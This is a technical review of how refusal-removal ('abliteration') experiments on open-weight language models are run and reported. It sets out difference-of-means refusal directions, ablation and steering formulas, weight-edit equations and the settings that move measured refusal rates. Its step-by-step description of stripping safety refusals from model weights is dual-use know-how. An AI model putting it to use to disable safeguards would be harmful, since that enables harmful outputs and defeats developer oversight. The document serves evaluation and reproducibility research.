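# Reporting Standards and Reproducibility of Refusal-Removal Experiments in Language Models

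## What a refusal-removal experiment is and how its refusal rate is produced

A refusal-removal experiment changes a language model so that it declines fewer requests, then measures how often it still declines. The refusal rate is the share of test prompts for which the experimenter counts the model's answer as a refusal. Researchers run these experiments to learn how refusal works inside a model and how well safety training survives when anyone can alter the model. Hobbyists run them to get a model that answers everything. Both groups usually publish the result as a single percentage, and the same model can get very different percentages depending on how the experimenter produced them.

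### Refusal training, open weights and the residual stream

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developer first trains it to predict large amounts of ordinary text, and at that stage it will continue almost anything, including a request for something dangerous. Further training on conversations teaches it to follow instructions, and the part called refusal training teaches it to decline some of them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe the purpose of refusal training as letting a model turn down inappropriate or unsupported requests. Most refusal-removal work deals with harmful prompts, which are requests the developer wants the model to decline.

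Users of a hosted chatbot see only its answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, read its internal state and change the weights. Practitioners often call editing the weights to remove refusal "abliteration". In May 2026, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

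To see what such an edit touches, it helps to know how a model handles its input. Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list is a vector, and the numbers in it are activations. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. A layer does not replace a vector; it computes something and adds the result. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified:

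x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector at position i, Attn (attention) brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Since layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless something cancels it, so an experimenter can look for refusal in the stream.

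Before the model reads a user's message, a piece of code called the chat template wraps it in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Researchers often read the activations at one of the markers after the message, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything.

### The refusal direction, ablation and steering

The experimenter runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer and one token position. The refusal direction is the mean activation on the harmful prompts minus the mean activation on the harmless ones, and dividing it by its length gives a unit vector r. Each combination of layer and position yields its own vector, so the experimenter must choose among many candidates.

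There are two common ways to use the result. Directional ablation removes from an activation x whatever part of it lies along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x (multiply matching entries, then add) measures how far x extends along r. Activation steering instead adds a multiple of a vector v while the model runs:

x' = x + αv

The number α is the steering coefficient and sets the strength of the push.

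For example, suppose activations have only two entries, and the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). If a harmful prompt has activation x = (5, 5), its dot product with r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7r = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r because its dot product with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

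Steering with v = r and α = 5 moves the harmless average (1, 1) to the harmful average, (4, 5). Steering this way can make a model refuse harmless requests. A coefficient of −7 would move the harmful activation (5, 5) to the same point as ablation did, but it would move the harmless average to (−3.2, −4.6), well past the point (0.16, −0.12) where ablation would put it. The results differ because ablation removes each activation's own component along r, while steering adds the same vector to every activation.

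The toy example shows two reporting problems. A steering coefficient can't be interpreted without the length of the vector it multiplies, because α = 5 with the unit vector produces the same shift as α = 1 with the unnormalized vector (3, 4). Ablation also affects harmless prompts, because it removes their average component of 1.4 along r.

A weight edit makes ablation permanent by changing each matrix that writes into the residual stream so that the matrix can no longer write along r. Arditi and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to ablating the activations, provided the edit covers every such matrix.

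According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce refusal, and ablating it gives evidence on whether it is necessary for refusal. On the two models they tested, a single direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, though different extraction methods found different directions that worked about equally well. When the refusals came from an instruction to refuse everything, even five directions did not capture them reliably. Joad and colleagues similarly found that ablating a direction derived from safety prompts left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. "The refusal direction" is therefore shorthand for one of several directions, and a rate measured after removing it holds for the kind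 of refusal that the test prompts provoke.

### KL divergence

Since an edit also moves harmless activations, experimenters want a number for the side effects, and the usual one is KL divergence. It measures how far the edited model's predictions have moved from the original's. For every possible next token, take the logarithm of the original model's probability p divided by the edited model's probability q. Then average those logarithms, weighting each by p:

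KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. If the original model gives two possible tokens a probability of 50% each and the edited model gives them 75% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.14 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the edited model gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51 nats.

KL divergence can also measure an intervention's strength, and it may do so better than the length of the added vector, since two interventions of equal length need not be equally strong. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescaled one set of interventions to match a reference set on 304 grammar prompts where the model had to choose between "is" and "are". The reference flipped the answer as intended on 175 of them.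 Matching by vector length lost 11 of those flips, while matching by KL divergence lost none. The task did not involve refusal, and the matching used the model's outputs on the test prompts themselves, so they treat it as a diagnostic.

### One experiment from start to finish

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited ten open-weight models using several methods and documented the process in unusual detail. The models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model from Alibaba, and the methods included the difference of means.

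Young recorded the identifier of the exact revision of each original model he downloaded, since a publisher can replace files without renaming the model. He ran the models at their full published precision.

*Contrast prompts.* The direction came from 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. Other experiments have used fewer, such as 200 pairs (Wang and colleagues) or 32 prompts of each kind (Joad and colleagues). The topics of the harmless prompts also matter. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) describes an attempt to match them to the topics of the harmful prompts, which did not produce a usable direction.

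No choice of layers and strength is obviously best, so an automated search produced 100 candidate edits that differed in these settings.

*Selection among candidates.* Each candidate answered 100 development prompts, which an experimenter uses to search for and select an edit. Software counted refusals by phrase matching, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot" in a short opening stretch of each answer. It also measured KL divergence on 100 harmless prompts. Young discarded every candidate above a fixed KL ceiling and kept the one with the fewest refusals among the rest.

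Young's own results show that the ceiling is a weak guarantee against damage. He measured divergence only at the first token of the answer. Across 56 modified models, this number had almost no correlation with the change in benchmark scores (−0.03), while divergence over whole answers did correlate with it (−0.48). The work on topic-matched baselines computed KL over 50 tokens, so its figures and Young's are not on the same scale, even though both are called KL divergence.

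*Test prompts.* Young ran the final measurement on 972 held-out harmful prompts, which he had not used to make or select the edit. They came from four public benchmarks and a collection of malicious-code requests he compiled himself, and he fixed the list before generating any answers. He flagged 44 that exactly or nearly matched prompts in the dataset that supplied the contrast and development prompts, and reported results with and without them.

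Keeping development and held-out prompts apart matters because, in a search over 100 candidates, an edit can score best partly by happening to suit the 100 development prompts. In Young's data, the method that scored best on the development prompts also scored best on the held-out prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

The chosen model wrote one answer of up to 512 tokens to each prompt, using its own chat template and a one-sentence system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message). Decoding was greedy, meaning that the model took the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random.

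WildGuard served as the judge model, a separate model that, in place of a person, labels each answer as a refusal or not.

WildGuard labelled 200 of the edited model's 972 answers as refusals, a rate of 20.6%. The unedited model had refused 701, or 72.1%. The refusal rate that remains on harmful prompts after an edit, here 20.6%, is called the residual refusal. With 972 prompts the sampling error is modest, and Young gives a 95% interval of 18.2 to 23.2%. The error is larger in small tests. The topic-matched work screened its edits on 10 harmful prompts, and zero refusals out of ten is compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a true rate as high as 31%.

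A model can have a low residual refusal rate and still give answers that would not help someone with bad intentions. Among Young's larger edited models, another classifier judged only 75.1% of the non-refused answers harmful.

Each stage leaves the experimenter with decisions, and any of them can move the final number:

| Stage | Choices |
|---|---|
| Original model | exact revision; numerical precision |
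| Contrast prompts | source, number and topics of the harmful and harmless sets |
| Direction | layer and token position; plain difference of means or another method; one direction or several |
| Edit | activations or weights; which layers; ablation or steering; strength |
| Selection | number of candidates and random seed; development prompts; refusal count used in the search; limit on side effects |
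| Test prompts | source, number and type; overlap with earlier prompts |
| Generation | chat template and system prompt; greedy or random decoding; answer length; software and hardware |
| Scoring | phrase list or judge model; how much of the answer it covers; treatment of broken answers |
| Percentage | which prompts count in the total; comparison with the unedited model; allowance for chance |

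Edits sometimes leave a model producing repetitive or irrelevant text, which a phrase list will count as a non-refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a judge instructed to count irrelevant answers as refusals. Wang and colleagues count an ablation as successful only if the answer is coherent and not a refusal. The same broken answer could therefore lower the refusal rate in one laboratory and raise it in another.

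### Why the rate belongs to the chain

A refusal rate such as the 20.6% for Qwen2.5-7B depends on the particular edit, not just on the model or on whether it was abliterated. Young edited a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, by four methods, using the same held-out prompts, judge, KL ceiling and nominal search budget. The unedited model refused 89.9% of the prompts, and the four edited versions refused 14.0%, 38.0%, 40.4% and 74.3%. Young also ties his rates to the search budget and treats them as upper bounds on how much refusal an edit must leave, because other people's public edits of two of the newer models refused much less.

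The later stages can matter as much even when nobody changes the weights. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied only implementation details. The attack searches for a string of characters that gets the model to comply with a harmful request. Its success rate ranged from 71 to 85% with changes to the chat template, the filter on allowed characters and the numerical precision, and fell to 47% without a system message. The attack changes the prompt rather than the weights, but evaluating an edited model involves the same choices of template, precision and system message.

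Refusal rates can still be informative. In the two small models that Young edited twice with different random seeds, the choice of editing method accounted for 94% and 88% of the variance in refusal rates. A large gap between methods can therefore be detected despite considerable noise, but a gap of a few points between two reports that differ in unstated ways is probably not worth interpreting.

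### Three ways to check a rate

The established vocabulary gives little guidance to a reader who doubts the 20.6% and wants to check it, because "reproducible" has several meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls a result reproducible if an independent group obtains it with the original team's materials, and replicable if the group builds its own. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves replicability for studies that collect new data. Gundersen's *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) doesn't distinguish between the words, and its test is whether independent investigators reach the same conclusion from the documentation they received. For refusal rates, it is simpler to name the check after what the checker does.

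**Re-scoring** means labelling the stored answers again. It requires the full text of every answer, matched to its prompt, and the scoring rule. The rule includes either the phrase list or the judge model's name, version and instructions, as well as how much of each answer is scored. Since the answers do not change, a mismatch with the reported refusal rate points to the scoring or the arithmetic. A match does not show whether the model would give those answers again.

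Studies often understandably leave out the full answers because they respond to harmful prompts. For this reason, Young released only the label of each answer. Outsiders can recompute his percentages from the labels but cannot check whether any label is correct. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also withholds its refusal-bypass answers. It claims that readers can recompute every number from the released files, but expressly does not claim that they can regenerate the model outputs behind those numbers.

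**Re-running** means generating new answers from the released edited model. It requires the edited weights, test prompts, chat template, system prompt, decoding settings, answer length and scoring rule, and preferably the original software and hardware. If the new refusal rate doesn't match the published one, either something between the weights and the score differs from the original run, or the published rate was wrong for those weights.

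A checker needs to know how much a refusal rate varies between identical runs before calling a mismatch with the published rate a failed reproduction. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often does not. Computers process prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change one token, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, only 12 to 58% of answers were identical across repeated runs, and 1.0 to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. The flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. A re-run that differs from the published rate by a point or two is therefore very weak evidence for or against it.

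**Re-creation** means making the edit again from its description, which requires everything in the table above, down to the seed of the search. It is the hardest check to pass, and its failures are the hardest to interpret because a missing setting, an unlucky search, different hardware and an exaggerated claim can all look alike. For example, the publisher of one edited version of Qwen3.8-27B reported 0 refusals on 100 development prompts. Young used the same editing method with the same default settings and counted 59 refusals in one run and 63 in another. He does not conclude that the publisher's figure was false, and he lists running the publisher's exact edit through his own process as future work. In his own experiments, rebuilding certain edits on a different graphics processor from the one used in the search changed the count by 5 to 9 refusals in 100, compared with at most 2 on the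 original machine.

Gundersen argues that the less of the original material a checker reuses, the more general the confirmed result, and he sees little value in someone else re-running the same code on the same hardware. That seems slightly too harsh for this field, since even a re-run would catch a mislabelled file or a wrong total. But he is right that a successful re-creation is worth more, because it confirms that the described method produces weights with such a refusal rate, while a re-run confirms the rate for only one set of weights.

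Together, the checks locate a fault. If re-scoring the stored answers gives the reported refusal rate but scoring new answers from the same weights does not, the problem is in generation. If the released weights behave as reported but a rebuilt edit does not, the problem is in the description of the edit or in chance variation in the search.

The documented problems with refusal rates fall at different stages of the chain:

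- the 2024 single-direction experiment: every stage, in the form that later work copied
- steering strengths and ablation settings missing from reports: the edit
- identical answers that phrase matching and judge models count differently: scoring
- one edited model facing different sets of prompts: test prompts
- a chat template and a quantiser (software that stores weights at lower precision) that altered a comparison: generation
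- the same prompts under other random seeds: generation, and selection where the search itself is random
- two public claims set against a disclosure list: the whole chain, as an outsider finds it

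## The 2024 single-direction experiment and what it reported

Most refusal-removal work since 2024 starts from one experiment. The forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* previewed it. Arditi and colleagues released the full paper in June 2024, revised it twice by the end of October, and presented it at NeurIPS. The method was easy to copy because it needs no further training, and running a few hundred prompts through a model is enough to find the refusal direction.

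### Thirteen models, one direction each

The 13 chat models came from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34), Gemma (2 and 7), Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70) and Llama-3 (8 and 70). For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and used another 32 of each to choose among candidate directions. The harmful prompts came from several public collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions.

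They also removed prompts that appeared in their test sets. This step is easy to skip, but public prompt collections overlap considerably. Of the 44 overlapping prompts that Young flagged in his own test set, 17 came from JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts, which are also the main test set in the 2024 paper.

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the user's message has 160 candidate directions. Writing out full answers for each would take a long time. The selection therefore used a quick score that looks only at the first token of the answer:

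s = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability that the model assigns to tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I". The score is about 2.2 when P is 90%, 0 when P is 50%, and about −2.2 when P is 10%.

The procedure ablated each candidate in turn and chose the one with the lowest average score on the 32 harmful validation prompts, subject to three conditions:

- Adding the candidate had to push the average score on harmless prompts above zero, which roughly means making a refusal more likely than not.
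- Ablating it could not move the model's predictions on harmless prompts by more than a KL divergence of 0.1.
- It could not come from the last few layers, which are close to the point where the model turns its activations into words.

### Two scores for the same answers

For the main test, the experimenters ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token position while each model answered the JailbreakBench prompts. The models used greedy decoding and wrote at most 512 tokens per answer. Each answer received a refusal score and a safety score. The refusal score came from phrase matching, and its average over the prompts is the refusal rate. The safety score came from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content, and its average is the share of answers it classified as safe.

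Phrase matching counts gibberish as a non-refusal, but Llama Guard 2 would probably classify it as safe, so a fall in both scores is better evidence that the model complied than a fall in the phrase-matching score alone. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests, and ablation lowered both scores.

The converse test added the direction instead of removing it. The experimenters gave the models 100 harmless Alpaca instructions and added the difference between the two means, at its original length, to all token positions at the one layer it came from. Models that normally answered such instructions now refused them. The test was not fully independent, because the selection rule had already discarded every candidate that failed to induce refusal on the validation prompts. But the rule could not have guaranteed that a suitable candidate existed in all 13 models, and the final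 test used fresh prompts.

Arditi and colleagues also describe the effect on other capabilities as minimal. The weight-edited models scored about as well as the originals on most benchmarks tested. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the edited models did consistently worse.

### What the paper discloses

Someone who wanted to re-create the 2024 edits would find most of what they need:

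| Setting | What the 2024 paper states |
|---|---|
| Models | names and sizes, but no exact revision of the files |
| Contrast prompts | sources and numbers, but no random seed for the draw |
| Direction | layer and token position for each model, and the full selection rule |
| Edit | every layer and token position, or every matrix that writes into the residual stream |
| Prompt format | the chat template for each family, without a system prompt |
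| Generation | greedy decoding, at most 512 tokens |
| Scoring | the phrase list, and Llama Guard 2 for safety |
| Results | charts for all 13 models, exact scores for one |
| Code | public |

The last two rows matter most for checking the results. Public code can fill many gaps in a paper's text, including the missing seed. But a reader who re-creates an edit and gets a refusal rate of, say, 6% can only compare it with the height of a bar in a chart, which is precise enough to reveal a gross failure but not a difference of a few points. The paper also reports one direction per model from one draw of prompts, so it doesn't show how much the rates would vary with another draw.

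Even with this documentation, the number of prompts used to build the direction is unclear. The paper states 128 prompts of each kind, while Joad and colleagues used 32 and described this as consistent with the method's "public implementation". Researchers could therefore build the direction from different amounts of data, depending on whether they followed the paper or that implementation, and still say that they had used the 2024 method.

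According to an appendix, the experimenters used the quick first-token score to filter the "test and validation" prompts. If "test" meant the JailbreakBench prompts, the unedited models' high refusal rates would partly reflect the removal of prompts they did not refuse. The phrase is probably a slip for "training and validation", since the main text refers to 100 JailbreakBench prompts throughout.

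### The effect of the system prompt

The paper does measure the effect of one setting directly. For six of the 13 models, Arditi and colleagues made the edit permanent in the weights and ran the models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on safety training. HarmBench reports an attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get an answer its classifier judges to be harmful compliance. (This is not simply 100% minus the refusal rate, because a useless answer counts as neither.) They ran each edited model with its developer's default system prompt and again without it:

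| Edited model | Success with default system prompt | Success without it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | +57.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | +54.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | +58.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | −4.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | −9.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | +1.2 |

The weights and the requests are the same in both columns. For Llama-2 70B, removing the system prompt raised the number of successes from 7 (4.4%) to 100 (62.9%) out of 159. A reader who saw only one of these rates would conclude either that the edit had failed on this model or that it had mostly worked. The ranking of models also changes, since the edited Qwen 7B looks far more compliant than the edited Llama-2 7B with system prompts but slightly less compliant without them.

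The likely reason is that Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model at length to be safe and avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only tells the model it is a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the edit does not impair the model's ability to follow instructions, so an edited Llama-2 model can still obey an instruction to be careful. This conjecture fits the later finding by Wang, Miehling and colleagues that even five directions did not reliably capture refusals that came from an instruction to refuse.

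HarmBench's rules call for the default system prompt, but Arditi and colleagues object that someone who holds the weights can leave it out. Both positions are reasonable because the results measure different things. Results with the system prompt describe an edited model deployed with the developer's instructions still in place, while results without it describe what the edit makes possible for someone who controls the whole setup.

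Readers can't use the size of the effect on Llama-2 to correct other reports. In the Qwen family the effect was small and went both ways, and with only 159 requests a change of a few points may be chance. When Beyer and colleagues ran a prompt-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out the system message lowered the success rate. If a report doesn't mention the system prompt, readers can't guess the size or sign of its effect. Since the chat templates in the 2024 paper contain no system prompt, its JailbreakBench charts are presumably closer to the "without" column.

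### One direction or several

The experiments show that each model tested has a direction whose removal stops most refusals of harmful requests. They don't establish whether other kinds of refusal depend on the same direction, so the paper's title can be read as a stronger claim than the experiments support.

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals, refusals of requests that were beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the directions for refusals about ability or missing information.

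They then ablated each direction on a common pool of harmful prompts that the unedited model had refused, and counted how many the model now answered:

| Direction from | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| one kind of refusal (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The choice of contrast prompts thus moved the result by more than 70 points on one model, although the formulas for the direction and the ablation stayed the same. The success of the mixed direction suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a component. An idealised calculation shows why mixing would help. Suppose each of the 11 unit directions is the sum of a shared part c and a part of its own, all at right angles to each other. If any two of the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, then c has a squared length of 0.5,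 and each direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with c. Averaging the 11 directions leaves c unchanged but shrinks the squared length of the rest from 0.5 to 0.5/11, so the average has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with c. The real directions are messier, but averaging them should have roughly the same effect. The 2024 directions may have benefited from this, since their harmful prompts came from several collections.

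These results fit poorly with the 2024 ones. The direction from a general set of safety prompts, which was the closest of the 11 to the 2024 direction, got answers to only 12.5% of the refused prompts on Qwen-7B-Chat and 14.1% on Llama-3-8B. Ablation had worked well on both models in 2024, as it had on 11 others. Joad and colleagues used fewer contrast prompts, their own procedure for choosing the layer, a wider mix of test prompts and a different scorer, so it is unclear which change is responsible. They also found that adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on the refusal rate.

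### The changing meaning of "difference in means"

Later work often names its method "difference in means" and cites the 2024 paper, but the operation has changed, in some cases only slightly and with good documentation. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the 2024 selection procedure and prompt counts, but doubled the permitted KL divergence to 0.2, chose refusal tokens separately for each of 14 languages and scored the answers with WildGuard. They found that a direction from English prompts sharply raised compliance in other languages too. This supports the 2024 result on different models, but because the settings changed, it extends the earlier work rather than checking any published rate.

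The term "refusal score" can also mislead, because papers use it for different measures. In the 2024 paper, it is a percentage based on phrase matching over the whole answer. In the multilingual study by Wang and colleagues, it is the first-token quantity s, a logarithm that can be negative and has no upper limit. The two scores therefore cannot be compared directly.

The edit itself has changed more. In its general form, a weight edit replaces each chosen matrix W by

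W' = W − λ r(rᵀW)

where r is the unit refusal direction and λ the strength of the ablation. Multiplying both sides by rᵀ shows what λ does: rᵀW' = (1 − λ)rᵀW. At λ = 1, the value in the 2024 paper, the matrix can no longer write anything along r. At λ = 0.5 it still writes half as much as before, and at λ = 1.5 it writes half as much in the opposite direction.

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four public editing tools that build on this formula. One searched automatically over layers and strengths, another looked for the layer where the direction was largest, and a third worked on a compressed copy of the model in a single pass. The fourth wrapped the model's layers to apply the change while the model ran. With each tool at its recommended settings, the change in score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranged from a gain of 1.5 points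 to a loss of 18.8. Both the tool and the model varied, so this range doesn't isolate the effect of either, but it does show that the same formula can lead to very different results.

In his 2026 study, Young ran "difference in means" inside a newer version of one of these tools and took care to say how it differs from the original:

| | 2024 procedure | Searched version in Young's 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
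| Token position of the direction | chosen by the selection rule | always the last token of the prompt |
| Layer of the direction | one layer, chosen by the selection rule | chosen by search; may blend two neighbouring layers or use each layer's own direction |
| Strength | complete removal everywhere | chosen by search; varies by layer and may exceed complete removal |
| Matrices edited | all that write into the residual stream, including the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors | only the output matrices of attention and of the MLP |

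*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* describes the 2024 paper as editing only the attention and MLP output matrices, although that paper also edited the embedding matrix. Leaving out the embedding matrix breaks the exact equivalence between editing the weights and ablating the activations, because the embedding can still write along r. Young did not test this omission separately, so its effect on the refusal rate is unknown.

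Even an exact copy of the 2024 weight edit can also have a different effect in some newer models, which rescale the output of each attention or MLP block, entry by entry, before adding it to the residual stream. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8), an edited matrix might write (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If the model then multiplies the second entry by 2, the stream receives (0.8, −1.2), whose dot product with r is 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48, so the rescaling has put back some of the direction that the edit removed.

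Four of the eight larger models that Young edited have this design. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, gave more refusals after the searched difference-in-means edit than before it, and Young marks the edit as failed. He did not measure how much of the direction survived in the stream, so the rescaling is only a possible cause. If a report gave only "difference in means, Gemma-4-31B", readers could not tell whether the 2024 method does not work on this model or the software no longer carries it out.

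## Steering strengths and ablation settings left out of reports

"We steered with coefficient 8" and "we ablated the refusal direction" don't specify the size of the intervention. That size depends on settings that papers often omit, and a few published measurements show how much those settings can change a result.

### What a steering coefficient leaves open

Suppose an experimenter computes a difference-of-means vector of length 8 at a layer where a typical activation has length 80, then steers with "coefficient 8". If the experimenter first normalised the vector (divided it by its length), steering adds a vector of length 8, which is 10% of the activation's length. If not, it adds a vector of length 8 × 8 = 64, or 80% of the activation's length. Both would appear in a paper as α = 8, but the first may do very little, while the second overwhelms much of what the model had computed up to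 that layer.

Raw vectors differ in length much more than this example might suggest. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated an experiment by Maar and colleagues that steers models towards or away from rhyming. The original protocol multiplies the unnormalised vector by the same number in every model:

| Model | Length of the vector | Push at a multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
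| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 116.1 | 174.2 |

The same multiplier gives a steering push 29 times as long in the last model as in the first. Steering cut the share of rhyming lines from 60% to 30% on Llama 3.2 3B, but raised it by 20 points on Gemma 2 2B at a multiplier of 1.0. Jacopin found that the effects still had opposite signs when the pushes had the same length. But the evidence for this is weak, because the drop on Llama was only six lines, which implies a test of about 20 lines.

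Normalising the steering vector makes the length of the added vector explicit, but the same coefficient can still have very different effects in different models. Joad and colleagues used unit vectors throughout, and their models refused almost everything at coefficients of 100 for Gemma-2-9B, 15 for Qwen-7B-Chat and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. Gemma's activations are probably larger, which would fit the long Gemma vector that Jacopin measured. Readers could check this if authors reported the typical activation length at the steered layer along with the coefficient.

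A steering vector's length is sometimes hard to work out even from a full description. Joad and colleagues also built steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, each with its own vector. They averaged ten of these vectors, and their formula doesn't rescale the average. If the ten were unit vectors, their average would have length 1 if they all pointed the same way and 0.32 if they were all at right angles to each other, so a coefficient of 60 would give a push of 60 in the first case and 19 in the second.

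The effect of a coefficient also depends on which layers are steered and how many. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a push of 8 at each of ten layers adds up to 80, the full length of the activation in the example above. Joad and colleagues found that their autoencoder vectors needed a smaller coefficient at later layers to produce the same behaviour, although activations tend to grow from layer to layer, which would suggest a larger one. They also needed a smaller coefficient when they added the vector at every generated token instead of every second or third. Refusals still rose with the coefficient, and the shape of the curve hardly changed, so their qualitative finding doesn't depend on these choices. However, a coefficient from one set-up can't be carried over to another.

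Within one layer, an experimenter can intervene on the residual stream before attention, between attention and the MLP, or after the MLP. They can also read or edit the output of attention or the MLP before the layer adds it to the stream. Young cites a 2026 study by Bosco and Srinivasan in which, at a fixed strength, a direction estimated from a layer's own output controlled refusal but one estimated from the summed stream did not. Jacopin describes earlier code that mistakenly read activations after the MLP and found features for rhyming words active at the last token of the prompt. Those features had activations of exactly zero at the point the feature-finding network was built for.

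Authors also differ over which tokens to steer. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at every token position, Jacopin's main experiments intervene at a single token, and other experimenters steer only the tokens that come after the prompt. For reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, the result also depends on how the experimenters handle that text. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested one such model on 100 harmful prompts. They found that steering reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model generated new reasoning under steering.

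### One direction at four strengths

Even a fully specified coefficient is only one point on a curve. Joad and colleagues published the curve for each of their 11 directions on Gemma-2-9B. Here the direction adds refusals instead of removing them. It comes from requests that treat the model as a human being, and the test set contains 100 prompts the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones:

| Coefficient | Refusal rate, harmful prompts | Refusal rate, harmless prompts |
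|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 24% |
| 30 | 95% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 66% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% |

Someone who reported only the harmful prompts would conclude that a tenfold increase in steering strength barely matters. Someone who reported both harmful and harmless prompts, but only at a coefficient of 10, could describe the direction as fairly selective, since the model still answers three quarters of the harmless prompts. At 100, the same direction makes the model refuse nearly everything. All of these claims would be accurate about the same model, direction and prompts.

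The curve also needs a starting point, which is the refusal rate without steering. According to the paper, the unsteered model refuses 50% of each group, because the experimenters chose the prompts that way. But at a coefficient of 10, all 11 directions gave refusal rates of only 20 to 29% on harmless prompts. Steering towards refusal would then have roughly halved the refusal rate, which makes little sense unless the sweep used different prompts. The corresponding sweep on Llama-3-8B includes the unsteered model, which refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. If Gemma's unsteered refusal rates also differed from the stated 50%, a reader can't tell how much of the 95% is due to steering.

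The choice of strength also affects how directions compare. In the previous section, Joad and colleagues' 11 directions had nearly the same effect when added. This is true at a coefficient of 100, where the refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 88 to 100%, leaving little room for differences. At a coefficient of 30, it ranged from 38 to 82%. For all the directions, the refusal rate reaches its ceiling on harmful prompts first and then on harmless ones, but some directions get there at a much lower coefficient.

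The paper also gives a rule for choosing the coefficient, which is to take the smallest value at which the model refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts while refusals of harmless prompts stay below an unstated threshold. In the sweep, 10 of the 11 directions met the first condition at a coefficient of 10, yet the main comparison uses 100. An appendix calls the values in the main comparison "saturated", so the rule apparently didn't apply to them. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because Joad and colleagues published the whole sweep, which most authors don't do.

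When researchers use steering to remove refusal, increasing its strength worsens the model's answers to ordinary questions and eventually produces broken text, which scorers count inconsistently. A residual refusal rate reported at one strength is of little use without a measure of this damage.

### Equal lengths and unequal effects

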